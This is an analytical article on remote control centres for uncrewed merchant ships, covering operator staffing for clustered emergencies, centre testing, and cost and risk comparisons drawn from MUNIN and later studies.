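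Massterly expects automation to take over from the lookout and the helmsman when ships are navigated from shore. Each operator would act as the officer of the watch, and one supervisor would act as master for a group of operators. The company's diagram shows three operators under one supervisor, so a second person would be available when one operator was busy. Massterly expected to transfer six masters, four navigators, four electro-technical officers and a chief engineer to the centre once its ships were fully autonomous.

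One operator may be able to supervise several ships, even though this has not been demonstrated. Few companies have several uncrewed ships to test with, and those companies have commercial reasons to keep their results private. But a regulator considering an application for six ships per operator would have no published performance record to compare it with.

### Staffing for the worst hour

Average call rates make supervision look easy. Suppose each of six ships needs unplanned help once in 1,000 hours, and each call occupies the operator for half an hour. The desk gets about 53 calls a year. If the calls are independent, the chance that a new one arrives while the operator is busy with another ship is

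5 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.25 per cent.

Two calls would then overlap only about once in seven or eight years, and a relief operator could take the second.

Calls are not independent, though, because ships crossing the same sea may enter the same fog bank or gale and reach the limits of their automation within minutes of each other. Conventional ships each have their own captain, so this creates no shortage there, but an operator ashore may go from having little to do to facing six emergencies at once.

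The captains in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues attributed about 14 per cent of emergency calls to weather. At the same share, about seven of the desk's 53 calls a year would be about weather. If these always came from all six ships together, the desk would receive six calls at once about every ten months. This rough calculation makes an extreme assumption about clustering, but it leaves the average call rate unchanged.

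How many ships one person can then handle depends on the deadline. Suppose all the ships call at the same moment with the same T_DL, and the operator deals with them one by one. Each takes T_MR to understand and a further time T_S to sort out. The number the operator can reach in time is at most

1 + (T_DL − T_MR) / (T_MR + T_S), rounded down.

With a ten-minute deadline, one minute to understand each ship and three minutes to deal with it, one operator can handle three ships. The operator is ready to act on the first ship after one minute, the second after five and the third after nine. The fourth would have to wait thirteen minutes, by which time it would have entered its fallback state. The centre would need a second operator to reach all six ships in time.

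The calculation assumes that each problem is over in three minutes, but fog can last all day. If the ships' automation can't handle it, each ship needs its own operator until the fog lifts, so a desk that normally has one operator needs six.

Researchers on road vehicles face the same problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of how to control automated vehicles remotely at road works, cites a question that Hashimoto and colleagues raised about small automated carts: if one person manages N carts and has to take over one, how many additional operators, up to N − 1, do the others need? Under constrained autonomy, the remaining ships need no additional operators as long as they can operate without help, but in a gale each of them may need an operator.

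Methods from road freight need adapting before shipowners can use them. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) covers fleets with between 0.3 and 1 remote operator per truck and takeovers that need up to three minutes of preparation. It measures service by the percentage of trips on which a truck's wait for an operator stays within an agreed maximum. Meeting that limit on most trips isn't enough for a shipowner, because too long a wait delays a truck in a depot but may cause a collision when a ship is in a close encounter.

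Centres have alternatives to keeping six operators at every desk. They can use weather forecasts to call in extra staff hours ahead, and ships can slow down or change route before conditions worsen. A manager could also give each operator ships in different seas, so that one storm does not affect them all and six calls at once are less likely. But Murai found that operators need to know the waters, so someone responsible for ships off Norway, Portugal and Japan would be more likely to misunderstand a call.

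Other shared failures come without warning. Jamming could deprive every ship in an area of its position signal, and a faulty software update could affect a whole fleet. Extra operators cannot help if the link itself fails. MARIN examined this risk in a study of remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that a vessel without a reliable fallback, such as automation that can hold a safe position or track, must keep a competent operator in the wheelhouse so that someone can regain control in time.

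### Testing a centre before it opens

Designers can look for such problems before they hire anyone. *Adopting the CRIOP Framework as an Interdisciplinary Risk Analysis Method* (2021) proposes adapting CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), a method for checking control rooms. Engineers originally developed it for the Norwegian offshore industry. Designers choose critical scenarios and work through them with the future operators.

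One scenario for a remote control centre might begin with fog reaching four of an operator's six ships while the relief operator is dealing with an engine fault. The group would go through it minute by minute, asking which alert the operator sees first, whether the screen shows which ship has the shortest deadline, who may decide to let one of the ships stop, and who is watching the two ships still in clear weather.

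The paper recommends describing the system's limits by its operational envelope, which suits the method well because the envelope already specifies who is responsible for each function in each situation. Every planned transfer of responsibility is a possible scenario, and the group may discover that the plan assigns the same supervisor to two places at once.

Centres need timed trials as well as tabletop discussions, which can reveal a missing staff member or a confusing screen but can't measure how quickly a tired operator will react at night. During the trials, operators should be doing their normal other work and not know when the alert will come. The trials should record the average and slowest response times, and whether the operators then steer safely.

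### A ship that turns for the wrong reason

Alerts do not help when the automation fails to detect its own mistake. A false radar echo or a faulty position reading may cause a ship to turn away from an obstacle that does not exist and head towards a real one. The system does not request help because its sensor data indicate that the ship is avoiding danger.

The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes research into whether people ashore could catch such mistakes. The researchers defined the conditions for monitoring ships near the coast from a remote control centre and checked them in simulations and at sea. They then examined whether an operator's wider view of the area could reveal a hazardous deviation in time to act. Maritime practitioners tried out the tools and scenarios in "shadow trials".

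The task is difficult because uncrewed ships are supposed to deviate from their planned routes. An operator who sees a ship turn in apparently empty water has to decide whether it has detected a kayak too small to appear on the operator's screen or is reacting to nothing. Overriding the turn could cause the accident the ship was trying to avoid, but waiting could let a wrong turn become dangerous.

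According to the university, the project demonstrated that operators can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time. Its summary gives no success rates or response times, so it's hard to judge how often they would do so. Under constrained autonomy, nobody may be looking at the ship when it turns, so an owner who relies on people to catch these mistakes has to pay for at least some continuous watching. Software could alert the centre to every unplanned turn, but in busy waters it would send a great many alerts.

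The trials also raised the concern that people might blame operators for automation failures over which the operators had no meaningful influence. The researchers want better ways for operators to contribute what they know without taking full control of the ship. For example, an operator might tell the software that an echo is a known buoy and let it replan the course. That would be faster than steering by hand, so the operator could return to the other ships sooner.

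## What does remote supervision cost, and what does it save?

A control centre can save money because its staff look after many ships, while a crew looks after only one. But an uncrewed ship also has costs that a crewed ship does not, and the saving shrinks if each operator can supervise only a few ships.

The most detailed published comparison still comes from MUNIN. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015) compared a 230-metre bulk carrier with a crew of 20 to an uncrewed version carrying the same cargo. The figures are more than ten years old and assume a mature industry, in which one centre monitors 90 ships and can hire experienced operators.

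### A centre for 90 ships

MUNIN's plan has 27 seats staffed around the clock. Fifteen are for operators, who watch six ships each. The other twelve are for relief operators, supervisors, engineers and captains, three of each. Each seat needs 5.7 employees, because they work in three shifts and also take holidays, fall ill and attend training. Adding 15 daytime planners and administrators brings the total to 169 people, or fewer than two per ship.

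Kretschmann and colleagues assumed that an operator would earn the same as a ship's third officer under an international wage agreement. With 35 per cent added for the employer's contributions, this comes to about 47,700 dollars a year. The 169 employees cost 10.4 million dollars a year in total. Rent, power, software and training cost another 873,957 dollars a year. Equipment adds a one-time cost of 2.1 million dollars, about half of it for the situation rooms.

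The table shows what this means for one ship. The last figure is the least certain. MUNIN had not worked out how crews would get on and off the ship near port, so the analysis simply added 20 per cent to the cost of each port call.

| Item | Yearly effect per ship |
|---|---|
| Crew wages, travel and food | Saves $945,000 |
| Crew supplies, life-raft servicing and some spare parts | Saves $67,000 |
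| Centre staff | Costs $116,000 |
| Centre running costs | Costs $9,700 |
| Centre equipment, spread over its life | Costs about $2,400 |
| Maintenance crews in port | Costs $135,281 |
| Crews who board for arrival and departure | Costs $300,000 |

The owner's net saving is about 449,000 dollars a year, before any change in fuel use or the price of the ship. Supervision is a fairly small part of the new costs. The centre costs about 128,000 dollars per ship, while the people who still have to go aboard cost more than three times as much. Doing without the centre could therefore save an owner at most about 128,000 dollars per ship.

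*Costs and Benefits of Autonomous Shipping* (Ziajka-Poznańska and Montewka, 2021), a review of 19 publications, points out that the MUNIN team's estimates do not include the cost of getting people onto the ship in an emergency. It also finds that the literature largely leaves out insurance, cyber security and contingency operations.

### Savings over the ship's lifetime

Kretschmann and colleagues added up the costs of the conventional and uncrewed ships over 25 years. They discounted future costs by 8 per cent a year, so saving one dollar every year for 25 years is worth about 10.70 dollars at the start. On this basis, the conventional ship costs 158.4 million dollars to buy and run. The uncrewed ship's advantage depends on the scenario.

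| Scenario | Assumptions | Lifetime gain over the conventional ship |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ship costs 10% more to build; both ships burn heavy fuel oil; the uncrewed ship uses less | $7.0m |
| Reduced crew only | As base, but without the fuel saving | $1.1m |
| Diesel on the uncrewed ship only | As base, but the uncrewed ship needs a more expensive fuel | Loss of $29.7m |
| Diesel on both ships | As base, with the same expensive fuel for both | $8.5m |
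| Best case | Ship costs 20% less to build; expensive diesel on both ships; no boarding crews for port calls | $23.3m |
| Partly unmanned bridge | Two officers fewer; the centre watches the ship while the bridge is empty | $0.86m, before paying for the navigation system |

The base gain is only 4.4 per cent of the lifetime cost, so modest changes in the assumptions can eliminate it. If the uncrewed ship cost 20 per cent more to build instead of 10, the gain would fall to 3.6 million dollars. At about 30 per cent more, it would disappear.

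The large loss in the diesel scenario is serious because MUNIN's own engineers had concluded that an uncrewed ship should burn diesel, as heavy fuel oil is too risky and troublesome without engineers on board. The base scenario therefore relies on a fuel they had advised against unless it could be treated ashore first. Diesel was assumed to cost 64 per cent more per tonne, and the uncrewed ship would break even only if that difference fell to about 12 per cent. Since 2020, a worldwide limit on sulphur in ships' fuel has led many conventional ships to burn cleaner, more expensive fuel too. This probably makes the comparison less unfavourable to the uncrewed ship than it was in 2015.

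### How much comes from removing the deckhouse

The 5.9 million dollar difference between the base and "reduced crew only" scenarios is the value of the fuel an owner saves by designing a ship that nobody lives on. This saving makes up 84 per cent of the base gain.

Removing the deckhouse, cabins and related equipment takes about 910 tonnes off the ship's empty weight of 12,000 tonnes. Kretschmann and colleagues estimated that the lower weight would cut fuel use by 2.6 per cent. Lower wind resistance also reduces the propulsion power the ship needs by about 1 per cent in calm weather.

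Much of the rest comes from electricity. The uncrewed ship needs 154 kilowatts less for air conditioning, cooking, laundry and lighting. At the fuel price assumed in the analysis, generating that much power continuously would cost about 311,000 dollars a year, or 3.3 million over the ship's lifetime. More than half of the 5.9 million may therefore come from switching off the "hotel system", the analysis's term for these services.

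This estimate is shaky. Kretschmann and colleagues applied a container ship's 40 per cent cut in electricity use to a bulk carrier. They also assumed the saving would continue in port, when a maintenance crew of nine would be on board.

An owner also cannot get most of these savings by reducing the crew gradually, because the last two people on board still need cabins, heating, fresh water and a lifeboat. The deckhouse can be removed only when nobody lives on the ship, so its removal is an indirect benefit of whatever makes uncrewed operation possible, including the control centre.

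### Why seven million became 4.3 million

Kretschmann, Burmeister and Jahn soon lowered the MUNIN estimate of the lifetime gain to 4.3 million dollars in *Unmanned autonomous ships* (2016). They repeated that figure in *Analyzing the economic benefit of unmanned autonomous ships* (2017) and calculated that the uncrewed ship could break even at a freight rate 3.4 per cent lower than the conventional ship's.

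A lower assumed fuel price is the most likely reason. Ziajka-Poznańska and Montewka list the 2017 results for three scenarios, which can be compared with the 2015 results.

| Scenario | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced crew only | $1.1m | $0.5m |
| Base, with the fuel saving | $7.0m | $4.3m |
| Diesel on the uncrewed ship only | Loss of $29.7m | Loss of $19.2m |

The fuel saving was worth 5.9 million dollars in the 2015 analysis and 3.8 million in the 2017 one. The added cost of switching to diesel fell from 36.7 million to 23.5 million. Both amounts dropped to 64 per cent of the 2015 figures, as they would if all the fuel prices had been cut by about a third. The 2015 analysis had assumed crude oil at 125 dollars a barrel, and Kretschmann and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting fuel prices were well above actual prices at the time.

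Fuel would explain 2.1 million of the 2.7 million drop in the gain. Something else must explain the other 0.6 million, because the gain also fell in the scenario without a fuel saving.

### If each operator watches fewer ships

All these results assume six ships per operator, which nobody has shown to be workable. MUNIN's figures allow an estimate of the cost of having fewer ships per operator.

Suppose the centre still has 90 ships and pays each operator 47,700 dollars a year. Each operator's seat takes 5.7 employees to staff, which costs about 272,000 dollars a year. The lower staff costs in the table assume that the centre adds only operators. The higher ones assume that it also adds relief operators, supervisors, engineers and captains in the same proportion. Neither set includes extra desks or office space.

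| Ships per operator | Centre staff per ship, per year | Lifetime gain, base scenario | Lifetime gain, reduced crew only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | $116,000 | $7.0m | $1.1m |
| Three | $161,000 to $222,000 | $5.9m to $6.5m | $0 to $0.6m |
| One | $343,000 to $647,000 | $1.3m to $4.6m | Loss of $1.3m to $4.6m |

If the owner saves on fuel as well as crew, they can afford to have each operator supervise three ships instead of six, and in the base scenario they still gain with only one ship per operator. An owner who saves only on crew has almost no financial margin and may gain nothing even with three ships per operator.

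The savings from a partly unmanned bridge depend even more on how many ships each operator can watch. This design resembles the B ZERO project's unwatched bridge, but adds a centre that monitors the ship while the bridge is empty. Removing two of the four officers saves about 112,000 dollars a year, and the monitoring costs 31,000. If each operator could watch only one ship, operator costs would rise by about 77,000 dollars per ship, leaving the owner about 4,000 dollars a year to pay for the navigation system.

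The cost of remote supervision depends as much on operators' wages as on how many operators are needed. The third officer's pay that MUNIN assumed looks low for someone in charge of six ships, and the survey company OMS already requires its remote pilots to be qualified as masters. In *A task-based analysis of the economic viability of low-manned and unmanned cargo*, Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (2021) assumed that each operator would cost 108,000 to 172,000 euros a year, based on a Dutch captain's pay. If the crew being replaced still earned the wages MUNIN assumed, one operator per ship at the lower figure, converted at MUNIN's exchange rate, would use up nearly all of the 7 million dollar gain.

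### The first ship is the most expensive

A company with a single uncrewed ship cannot spread the centre's costs over 90 ships. The average employee in MUNIN's plan costs about 61,500 dollars a year, so staffing one seat around the clock costs about 350,000 dollars a year. That is more than a third of what the ship saves in crew costs. With three seats, such as for an operator, an engineer and a captain, the centre would cost 1.05 million dollars a year, more than the crew it replaced.

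Early centres will probably need more people per ship than MUNIN planned. Massterly expected to move 15 seafarers ashore once its ships were fully autonomous. If those 15 look after the three cargo ships that the Horten centre now monitors, there will be five people per ship, compared with fewer than two in MUNIN's planned centre.

Küchle, Burmeister and Pache (2022), in *Study on the Economic Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, estimated how much the size of a remote control centre affects the lifetime costs of a smaller bulk carrier in the Baltic. They compared a large centre, where each operator monitors several ships, with a small one, where operators control the ships directly. The lifetime costs include buying and running the ship but not fuel or port calls.

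| Arrangement | Centre cost per ship, per year | Lifetime cost | Gain over conventional ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ship | None | $40.4m | None |
| Large centre | $152,000 | $33.2m | $7.2m |
| Small centre | $549,000 | $37.3m | $3.1m |
| Centre for one ship | Not stated | $39.8m | About $0.6m |

The centre for one ship saves slightly more than it costs, but Küchle and colleagues doubt that this would hold in practice. A company would also have to change its procedures, develop a new maintenance strategy and fit one uncrewed ship into a fleet of crewed ones. They conclude that the technology may be too expensive to introduce for a single vessel.

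They were also optimistic about the ship's price, which they expected to be 2 per cent lower than a conventional ship's. If it were 10 per cent higher, as MUNIN assumed, the owner would pay about 2.8 million dollars more at delivery. The gain with a small centre would almost disappear, and the centre for one ship would lose about 2.2 million dollars.

The first ships may be much more expensive than that. Kooij and colleagues cite a cost of about 30 million euros for Yara Birkeland, roughly five times that of a conventional ship of its size. Batteries account for much of the difference, so the comparison is a poor guide to the price of automation, but owners of early ships still have to raise the money.

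### Coastal and container ships

MUNIN chose a bulk carrier on long voyages, but crew costs are a larger share of the budget on small coastal ships. Kooij and colleagues studied a 135-metre container ship sailing between Belfast and Antwerp. It needs two crews of 11, because one is at home while the other sails. At Dutch wages, the two crews cost 1.17 million euros a year, more than the crew of 20 on MUNIN's ship.

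They removed the crew in four steps.

| Step | People left on board at sea | Total crew saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automate navigation in open water | 8 | €67,200 |
| Automate mooring; move deck maintenance, paperwork and other tasks ashore | 3 | €566,400 |
| Automate all navigation and add a control centre | 2 | €782,400 |
| Remove the two remaining engineers | 0 | €1,173,600 |

Automating open-water navigation, which gets most of the attention, saves only 5.7 per cent of the crew cost. Most of the crew are on board to do other work, and the owner saves far more by finding another way to tie up the ship, paint it and secure the cargo.

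*Factors Influencing the Economic Feasibility of Unmanned Ships* (Kooij, 2022) extended the comparison to four sizes of container ship, using European crews and a cost of 195,700 euros per ship per year for the control centre's staff.

| Capacity in standard containers | One-way trips per year | Saving per year | Rise in building cost the ship could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 154 | €303,300 | 200% |
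| 750 | 105 | €552,100 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 33 | €1,672,600 | 49% |
| 18,000 | 11 | €1,908,500 | 18% |

The estimated savings for the two largest ships are probably too high. They are based on total crew costs that exceed the sum of the salaries Kooij lists, even allowing for two full crews per ship. Using the listed salaries would reduce the estimated saving on the 5,000-container ship by nearly 400,000 euros a year.

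Port calls greatly reduce the savings from removing the crew, because an uncrewed ship has to hire people for work its crew would have done. An agent to represent the ship and watch over the cargo costs 2,200 euros for each day in port, and every call adds charges for mooring and cleaning. A small ship that is in port every other day therefore spends much of its crew savings on people ashore. Very large ships call less often, but even a small percentage increase in their building cost is a lot of money. Kooij expects the first commercial uncrewed ships to be mid-sized European ones on fairly long routes.

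The savings depend most on the existing crew's wages. With an Algerian crew, which costs 78 per cent less than a Dutch one, only the largest of the four ships would still save money on its usual route. The other three could save money again if the control centre and port workers were also in a low-wage country.

Other estimates also vary widely. In one Norwegian network that Ziajka-Poznańska and Montewka describe, a large ship serves the main ports and smaller ships carry cargo onwards. Making only the smaller ships autonomous cut operating costs by about 11 per cent, and making the large one autonomous too cut them by 20 per cent in total. But an uncrewed ship with room for 600 standard containers cost 32 per cent more to build than a conventional one and gave its owner the same return, 13.5 per cent a year. *An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships*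 (2022) similarly reports preliminary estimates in which the higher cost of automation cancels out the saving on crew.

Most newer figures concern expectations. In Roland Berger's *Autonomous shipping industry survey 2025* (2025), 29 per cent of commercial respondents named crew reductions as the main benefit of automation. The consultancy also found a clear preference for keeping people in charge. The 2026 trial at Horten had one technician for three ships, but Massterly does not appear to have published the service's cost per ship.

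### Paying for a crew and a centre

The owners of Yara Birkeland and the ASKO ships today keep crews on board and also pay for control centres. Critics can fairly object that they are paying twice for the same job.

The third step in Kooij and colleagues' study shows how little such an arrangement may save. The captain goes ashore, two engineers stay on board, and a centre takes over the navigation. The owner saves 216,000 euros a year, the cost of two captains who take turns on board. The items in the study's cost table for the centre and the navigation system add up to between 158,800 and 231,400 euros, so the owner could gain up to about 57,000 euros a year or lose up to about 15,000. (The printed lower total, 138,300 euros, seems to leave out the supervisors.) These figures do not appear to include pay for a relief operator, which would add another 20,500 to 32,600 euros to the costs.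 Kooij and colleagues thought it "very possible" that this step would bring no financial benefit.

One reason is that a person on board is on call day and night, while a person ashore goes home after a shift. An owner needs about two employees to fill one job on a ship all year, but 5.7 to staff a seat in a centre around the clock. At equal pay, moving a single job ashore saves money only if one seat serves at least three ships. If somebody has to be on duty at all hours, Massterly's move from two ships per technician to three may therefore determine whether the work is cheaper ashore. A seat that replaces three officers who take turns on watch could break even with only one ship.

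The main reply to the objection is that the double cost is temporary. In Kooij and colleagues' final step, the last two engineers leave, which saves another 391,200 euros a year. The ship then needs no accommodation, which cuts its building cost by the equivalent of 92,000 euros a year. The extra costs are much smaller, at 24,000 to 36,000 euros for an engineer's share of the centre and about 37,000 for replacing the main engine with three diesel generators. On these figures, the owner gains more than 400,000 euros a year from a step that requires the centre.

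That reply depends on the ship reaching the final step. Three generators provide a backup if one fails, but they still have to run between ports without an engineer on board. Kooij and colleagues also considered fuel cells, which need less attention, but with them the ship would cost 1.4 to 7.4 million euros a year more than the conventional one. If the engineers have to stay, the owner keeps paying for both the crew and the centre.

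Owners can also delay the double cost. Kooij and colleagues suggest training the last few crew members as both navigators and engineers, as some Dutch companies have done, so that the ship can run for longer with a very small crew and no centre. A company with only one or two ships may find this cheaper than opening a centre early, but it would then have no experienced shore staff when it wanted to remove the last of the crew.

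## Why not automate the rare situations as well?

Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that full autonomy is a poor choice for merchant ships, even if engineers could achieve it. However, an owner with only one or two ships can hardly afford a control centre, and might prefer to spend the money on automation that handles every situation.

### Six reasons against full autonomy

They give six reasons:

1. People use a ship for a purpose, so somebody has to instruct it, and the instructions may change during the voyage.
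2. The law will still require a captain somewhere, with some measure of control over the ship.
3. A ship is valuable, and its owner is unlikely to leave it without supervision or any means of control.
4. It is doubtful whether designers can build a ship that operates safely without human help under today's rules.
5. Parts eventually fail, and ships meet conditions outside their operational envelope. People then have to restore the ship to normal or salvage it.
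6. If a control centre exists anyway, even just for supervision, leaving some of the complex situations to its operators usually costs less than automating them.

The first reason rules out only an extreme form of full autonomy. A shipping office could change a ship's destination by message during working hours without operating the ship, just as a passenger tells a taxi driver where to go without driving the taxi. The second and third reasons, about the law and the owner's exposure to loss, would apply even if the automation were excellent. The fourth may weaken as rules and technology change. The fifth shows that owners need repair crews and salvage companies, but these already serve conventional ships without watching them day and night.

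The sixth is the economic argument, which explains why an owner who already has a centre should use it. An owner deciding whether to have one needs to know what it costs and what could go wrong without it.

### Why automating half the hard cases saves little

By MUNIN's figures, leaving a hard case to someone already on duty is cheap. A ship that needs unplanned help once in 1,000 hours will need it about nine times a year. Staffing an operator's seat costs about 31 dollars an hour, so if the operator spends half an hour helping each time, that time costs about 140 dollars per ship per year.

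Software that halved the number of calls would therefore save 70 dollars of operator time per ship each year. Across 1,000 ships, that is 70,000 dollars a year, little more than the cost of one employee. That sum would have to pay for developing, testing and maintaining software for situations that each ship meets only a few times a year.

The owner is mostly paying for someone to be available. An operator with six ships would spend 0.3 per cent of the time on unplanned calls. Halving the calls would reduce this to 0.15 per cent, but the owner would still have to staff the position around the clock.

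Better automation might also let each operator supervise more ships. If the number rose from six to twelve, the owner would save between 23,000 and 53,000 dollars per ship per year, depending on whether the centre could also halve its relief operators, supervisors, engineers and captains. But the centre costs about 125,000 dollars per ship per year, so the owner would still pay at least 72,000 until the ships needed nobody at all. A company with one ship and one operator's seat has no other ships to share the operator, so it pays about 272,000 dollars a year for that seat until automation can handle every hard case.

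Rarer situations probably cost more to automate. Engineers will start with common, well-understood problems and finish with the rare and varied ones, which are the hardest to program and test. The owner therefore has to pay for the hardest work before receiving the largest part of the saving.

### How much extra risk would cancel the saving?

Suppose engineers finish the work and the owner closes the centre, saving its staff and running costs of about 125,000 dollars per ship a year. Kretschmann and colleagues priced a conventional ship at 34 million dollars, the average for a new bulk carrier of that size between 2002 and 2013. The saving disappears if closing the centre raises the yearly chance of losing the ship by

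125,000 / 34,000,000 = 0.37 percentage points.

That is one additional loss about every 270 years of operation for a single ship, or one every three years for a fleet of 90. The result depends heavily on what is at stake and how much the centre costs.

| Case | Yearly saving per ship | Value lost in an accident | Extra yearly chance of loss that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ship's price | $125,000 | $34m | 0.37 points |
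| Uncrewed ship costs 10% more, as MUNIN assumed | $125,000 | $37.4m | 0.33 points |
| Accident also does $100m of damage to others | $125,000 | $134m | 0.09 points |
| Centre has one operator per ship | $353,000 | $34m | 1.04 points |
| Ship worth only $5m | $125,000 | $5m | 2.5 points |

The 100 million and 5 million dollar figures are illustrative, and the one-operator case assumes that the centre adds only operators. The saving is also slightly overstated throughout, because somebody would still have to plan voyages and maintenance.

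The 0.37-point margin is large compared with the usual rate of ship losses. Kretschmann and colleagues report around 100 total losses a year in a world fleet of just under 100,000, or about 0.1 per cent. An unsupervised ship could therefore be lost more than four times as often as an average ship of that period before the centre would be worth its cost. If an unsupervised ship were no more dangerous than the average, a centre that prevented every loss would save only about 34,000 dollars per ship per year, much less than it costs.

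The value of the ship alone is therefore a weak reason to keep a centre, unless unsupervised ships are much more dangerous than crewed ones. Damage to others makes the case stronger. If each accident does 100 million dollars of damage to others, the permitted increase in risk is about equal to the average ship's total risk of loss. This damage can be large even if the ship survives. The container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal for six days when it ran aground in 2021.

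Smaller incidents matter too. Kretschmann and colleagues estimated from European reports that about 2 per cent of ships lose control each year, usually because of engine, propulsion or rudder trouble. A crew often fixes minor faults at once, but the same faults could stop an uncrewed ship. If a tow and the resulting delay cost a million dollars, one extra tow per ship every eight years would cancel the saving from closing the centre. Operators ashore could prevent only some of these incidents, for instance by restarting a system or slowing the ship before a part fails, because they cannot replace a broken pump remotely.

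Nobody knows how much a centre reduces these risks. A thesis written with MUNIN estimated that an uncrewed ship would be five to ten times less likely to collide or founder on the high seas than a crewed one. It attributed the difference to backup machinery, better sensors and fewer human errors. But the ship in that analysis had a control centre, so the estimate doesn't show how safe the ship would be without one.

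### How could anyone prove that it works?

An owner would have to show that the extra risk was small before closing the centre. In a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Rødseth explains why this is difficult. Authorities traditionally test a ship's equipment against fixed standards and certify its crew separately, assuming that trained people will cope with variations on the situations they have practised. If automation replaces the crew, the tests have to cover those variations as well.

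The classification society DNV proposed that autonomous ships should be as safe as crewed ones, but it isn't clear what that requires. Accident statistics show how often crews fail but not how many accidents they prevent, so nobody has a full account of what the automation would have to replace.

The number of situations also grows very quickly as conditions are added. Suppose designers describe a voyage by eight conditions, such as traffic, visibility and the state of the sensors, and each can take five values. This gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. If the ship may sail unattended only when every condition has one of its three easiest values, 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations remain. This removes more than 98 per cent of the combinations that designers would otherwise have to prove the ship can handle unattended.

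Tight constraints also give the operators more work. If each of the eight conditions is within its three easiest values 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all eight are within them only 85 per cent of the time. On average, nearly one of an operator's six ships would then need a person at any moment. Keeping calls down to one per ship in 1,000 hours requires much looser constraints, which leave far more to test.

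Some combinations of circumstances are so rare that tests yield too few examples. The risk of total loss is hard to measure for the same reason. To be 95 per cent confident that unsupervised ships are lost no more often than one in 1,000 a year, an owner would need about 3,000 ship-years without a loss, which would take a fleet of 90 ships 33 years. The break-even risk is higher, at about 0.47 per cent a year including the average ship's risk. Showing only that the risk stays below that level would take about 640 loss-free ship-years, or seven years for the same fleet. A major software update during that time could make the earlier results less relevant.

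Simulators can run many more encounters than ships at sea can. Rødseth's 2018 paper suggests varying the conditions at random, but notes that statistically meaningful results would still be hard to get for rare cases that nobody has met before. The simulated ships and weather must also behave realistically in those cases.

Learned systems are also hard to test. A neural network trained to recognise objects or avoid collisions comes with no description of what it can't handle, so testers could examine it in a million scenes and still not know how it would respond to the next unusual one. Constraining the system's autonomy gives them a limited set of conditions to cover.

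This is a good argument for constrained autonomy as a first step, but it leaves two gaps. Designers can guard against events that nobody has imagined only by excluding conditions in which surprises seem likely, such as a crowded strait in summer. And an operator who is assigned a rare case may still handle it badly. In the simulated ferry experiment, people with a full minute to act often took over too late to keep a safe distance. Regulators would need to test operators in rare situations too, and they would have the same shortage of examples.

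Rødseth did not expect constrained autonomy to solve the testing problem for fully autonomous functions, but thought it would provide useful experience. In *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, Arnaoot (2025) proposes collecting such experience in stages, from small vessels in controlled areas to ships in international waters, with people overseeing each stage. This would limit the harm from early mistakes. The last stage would still need its own evidence, because the performance of a small boat that stops quickly is a poor guide to how a large ship will manage in a gale.

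### Why ships might differ from cars

Carmakers have the same testing problem, yet Rødseth and colleagues observed in 2021 that carmakers were aiming to remove people completely from control of the vehicle, while the shipping industry largely expected to keep them. The figures below, from Rødseth's 2022 presentation *Cars and MASS*, help to explain the difference.

| | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €20,000 | €20 million |
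| Length of trip | Less than a day | 1 to 45 days |
| Typical speed | 100 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Range at which it detects obstacles | 50 m | 6,000 m |
| Time to react | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Number in the world | 1.3 billion | 96,000 |

The more a vehicle costs, the more supervision its owner can afford. MUNIN's centre costs 0.37 per cent of the ship's price each year. For a 20,000-euro car, the same share would be 74 euros, which would buy less than three hours of an operator's time at MUNIN's wages. The spending is also easier to justify for a ship because a ship can do far more damage than a car.

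A car at 100 km/h reaches a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead in about two seconds, which is too short for a remote operator to understand the situation. A ship at 30 km/h takes 12 minutes to reach a stationary obstacle 6,000 metres ahead, which would be ample. If the obstacle is another ship approaching at the same speed, the operator has six minutes, and the manoeuvre itself will take part of that. Near a harbour, a kayak might appear much closer than 6,000 metres.

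Ships therefore need full autonomy less than cars do, and carmakers can spread the cost of developing it over more vehicles. A billion-euro programme adds 1,000 euros to each of a million cars, but a million euros to each of a thousand ships.

The contrast is weaker for commercial road vehicles. An automated lorry replaces a paid driver, so its owner can afford far more than 74 euros of supervision, and researchers have simulated freight fleets with up to one remote operator per lorry. Not every difference the group lists clearly separates ships from road vehicles. For example, other drivers are as hard to predict as people steering other ships.

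### The case for full autonomy

Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that a fully autonomous ship is in one sense a simpler concept than one that cooperates with operators. It never has to alert anyone, explain a situation or wait for a reply. Full autonomy would eliminate four of the six kinds of failure that Norwegian researchers listed for shared control: operator errors, unnecessary interventions, and bad handovers in either direction. Automation errors and dangerous fallbacks would remain.

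This advantage is greatest when time is short. If a vessel appears 20 seconds before a collision, even mediocre software may do better than an excellent captain who is looking at another ship. Adding operators to the centre would not help.

A fully autonomous ship would also be safer from failures of the link to the control centre. Rødseth calls jamming the easiest cyberattack and warns that attackers would be tempted to use it if ships stopped whenever they lost contact. A supervised ship must therefore be able to continue alone for a while, so its owner is already paying for much of what full autonomy requires.

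It is much easier for a ship to survive an occasional loss of contact than to never need help. Suppose the link is down 1 per cent of the time and the ship needs an operator once in 1,000 hours. If the two are unrelated, the ship will need help while out of contact about once in 11 years. Without a centre, it would face such a situation alone about nine times a year. This protection would be lost if someone jammed the link when the ship was already in difficulty, or if a single power failure both cut the link and left the ship needing help.

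Onboard software could take over part of the operator's role. Arnaoot's proposed design has two separate controllers. The main one runs sophisticated navigation software, and a simpler backup checks its commands. If the main controller stops responding or issues a dangerous command, the backup cuts the main controller's power and steers the ship to the nearest safe place. Engineers can update the backup only through a physical connection, so an attacker cannot reprogram it remotely. This should protect well against a crashed computer or an obviously wrong rudder command. It would help less if both controllers relied on the same incorrect information about nearby traffic, and Arnaoot still wants people to monitor the ship and be able to override it.

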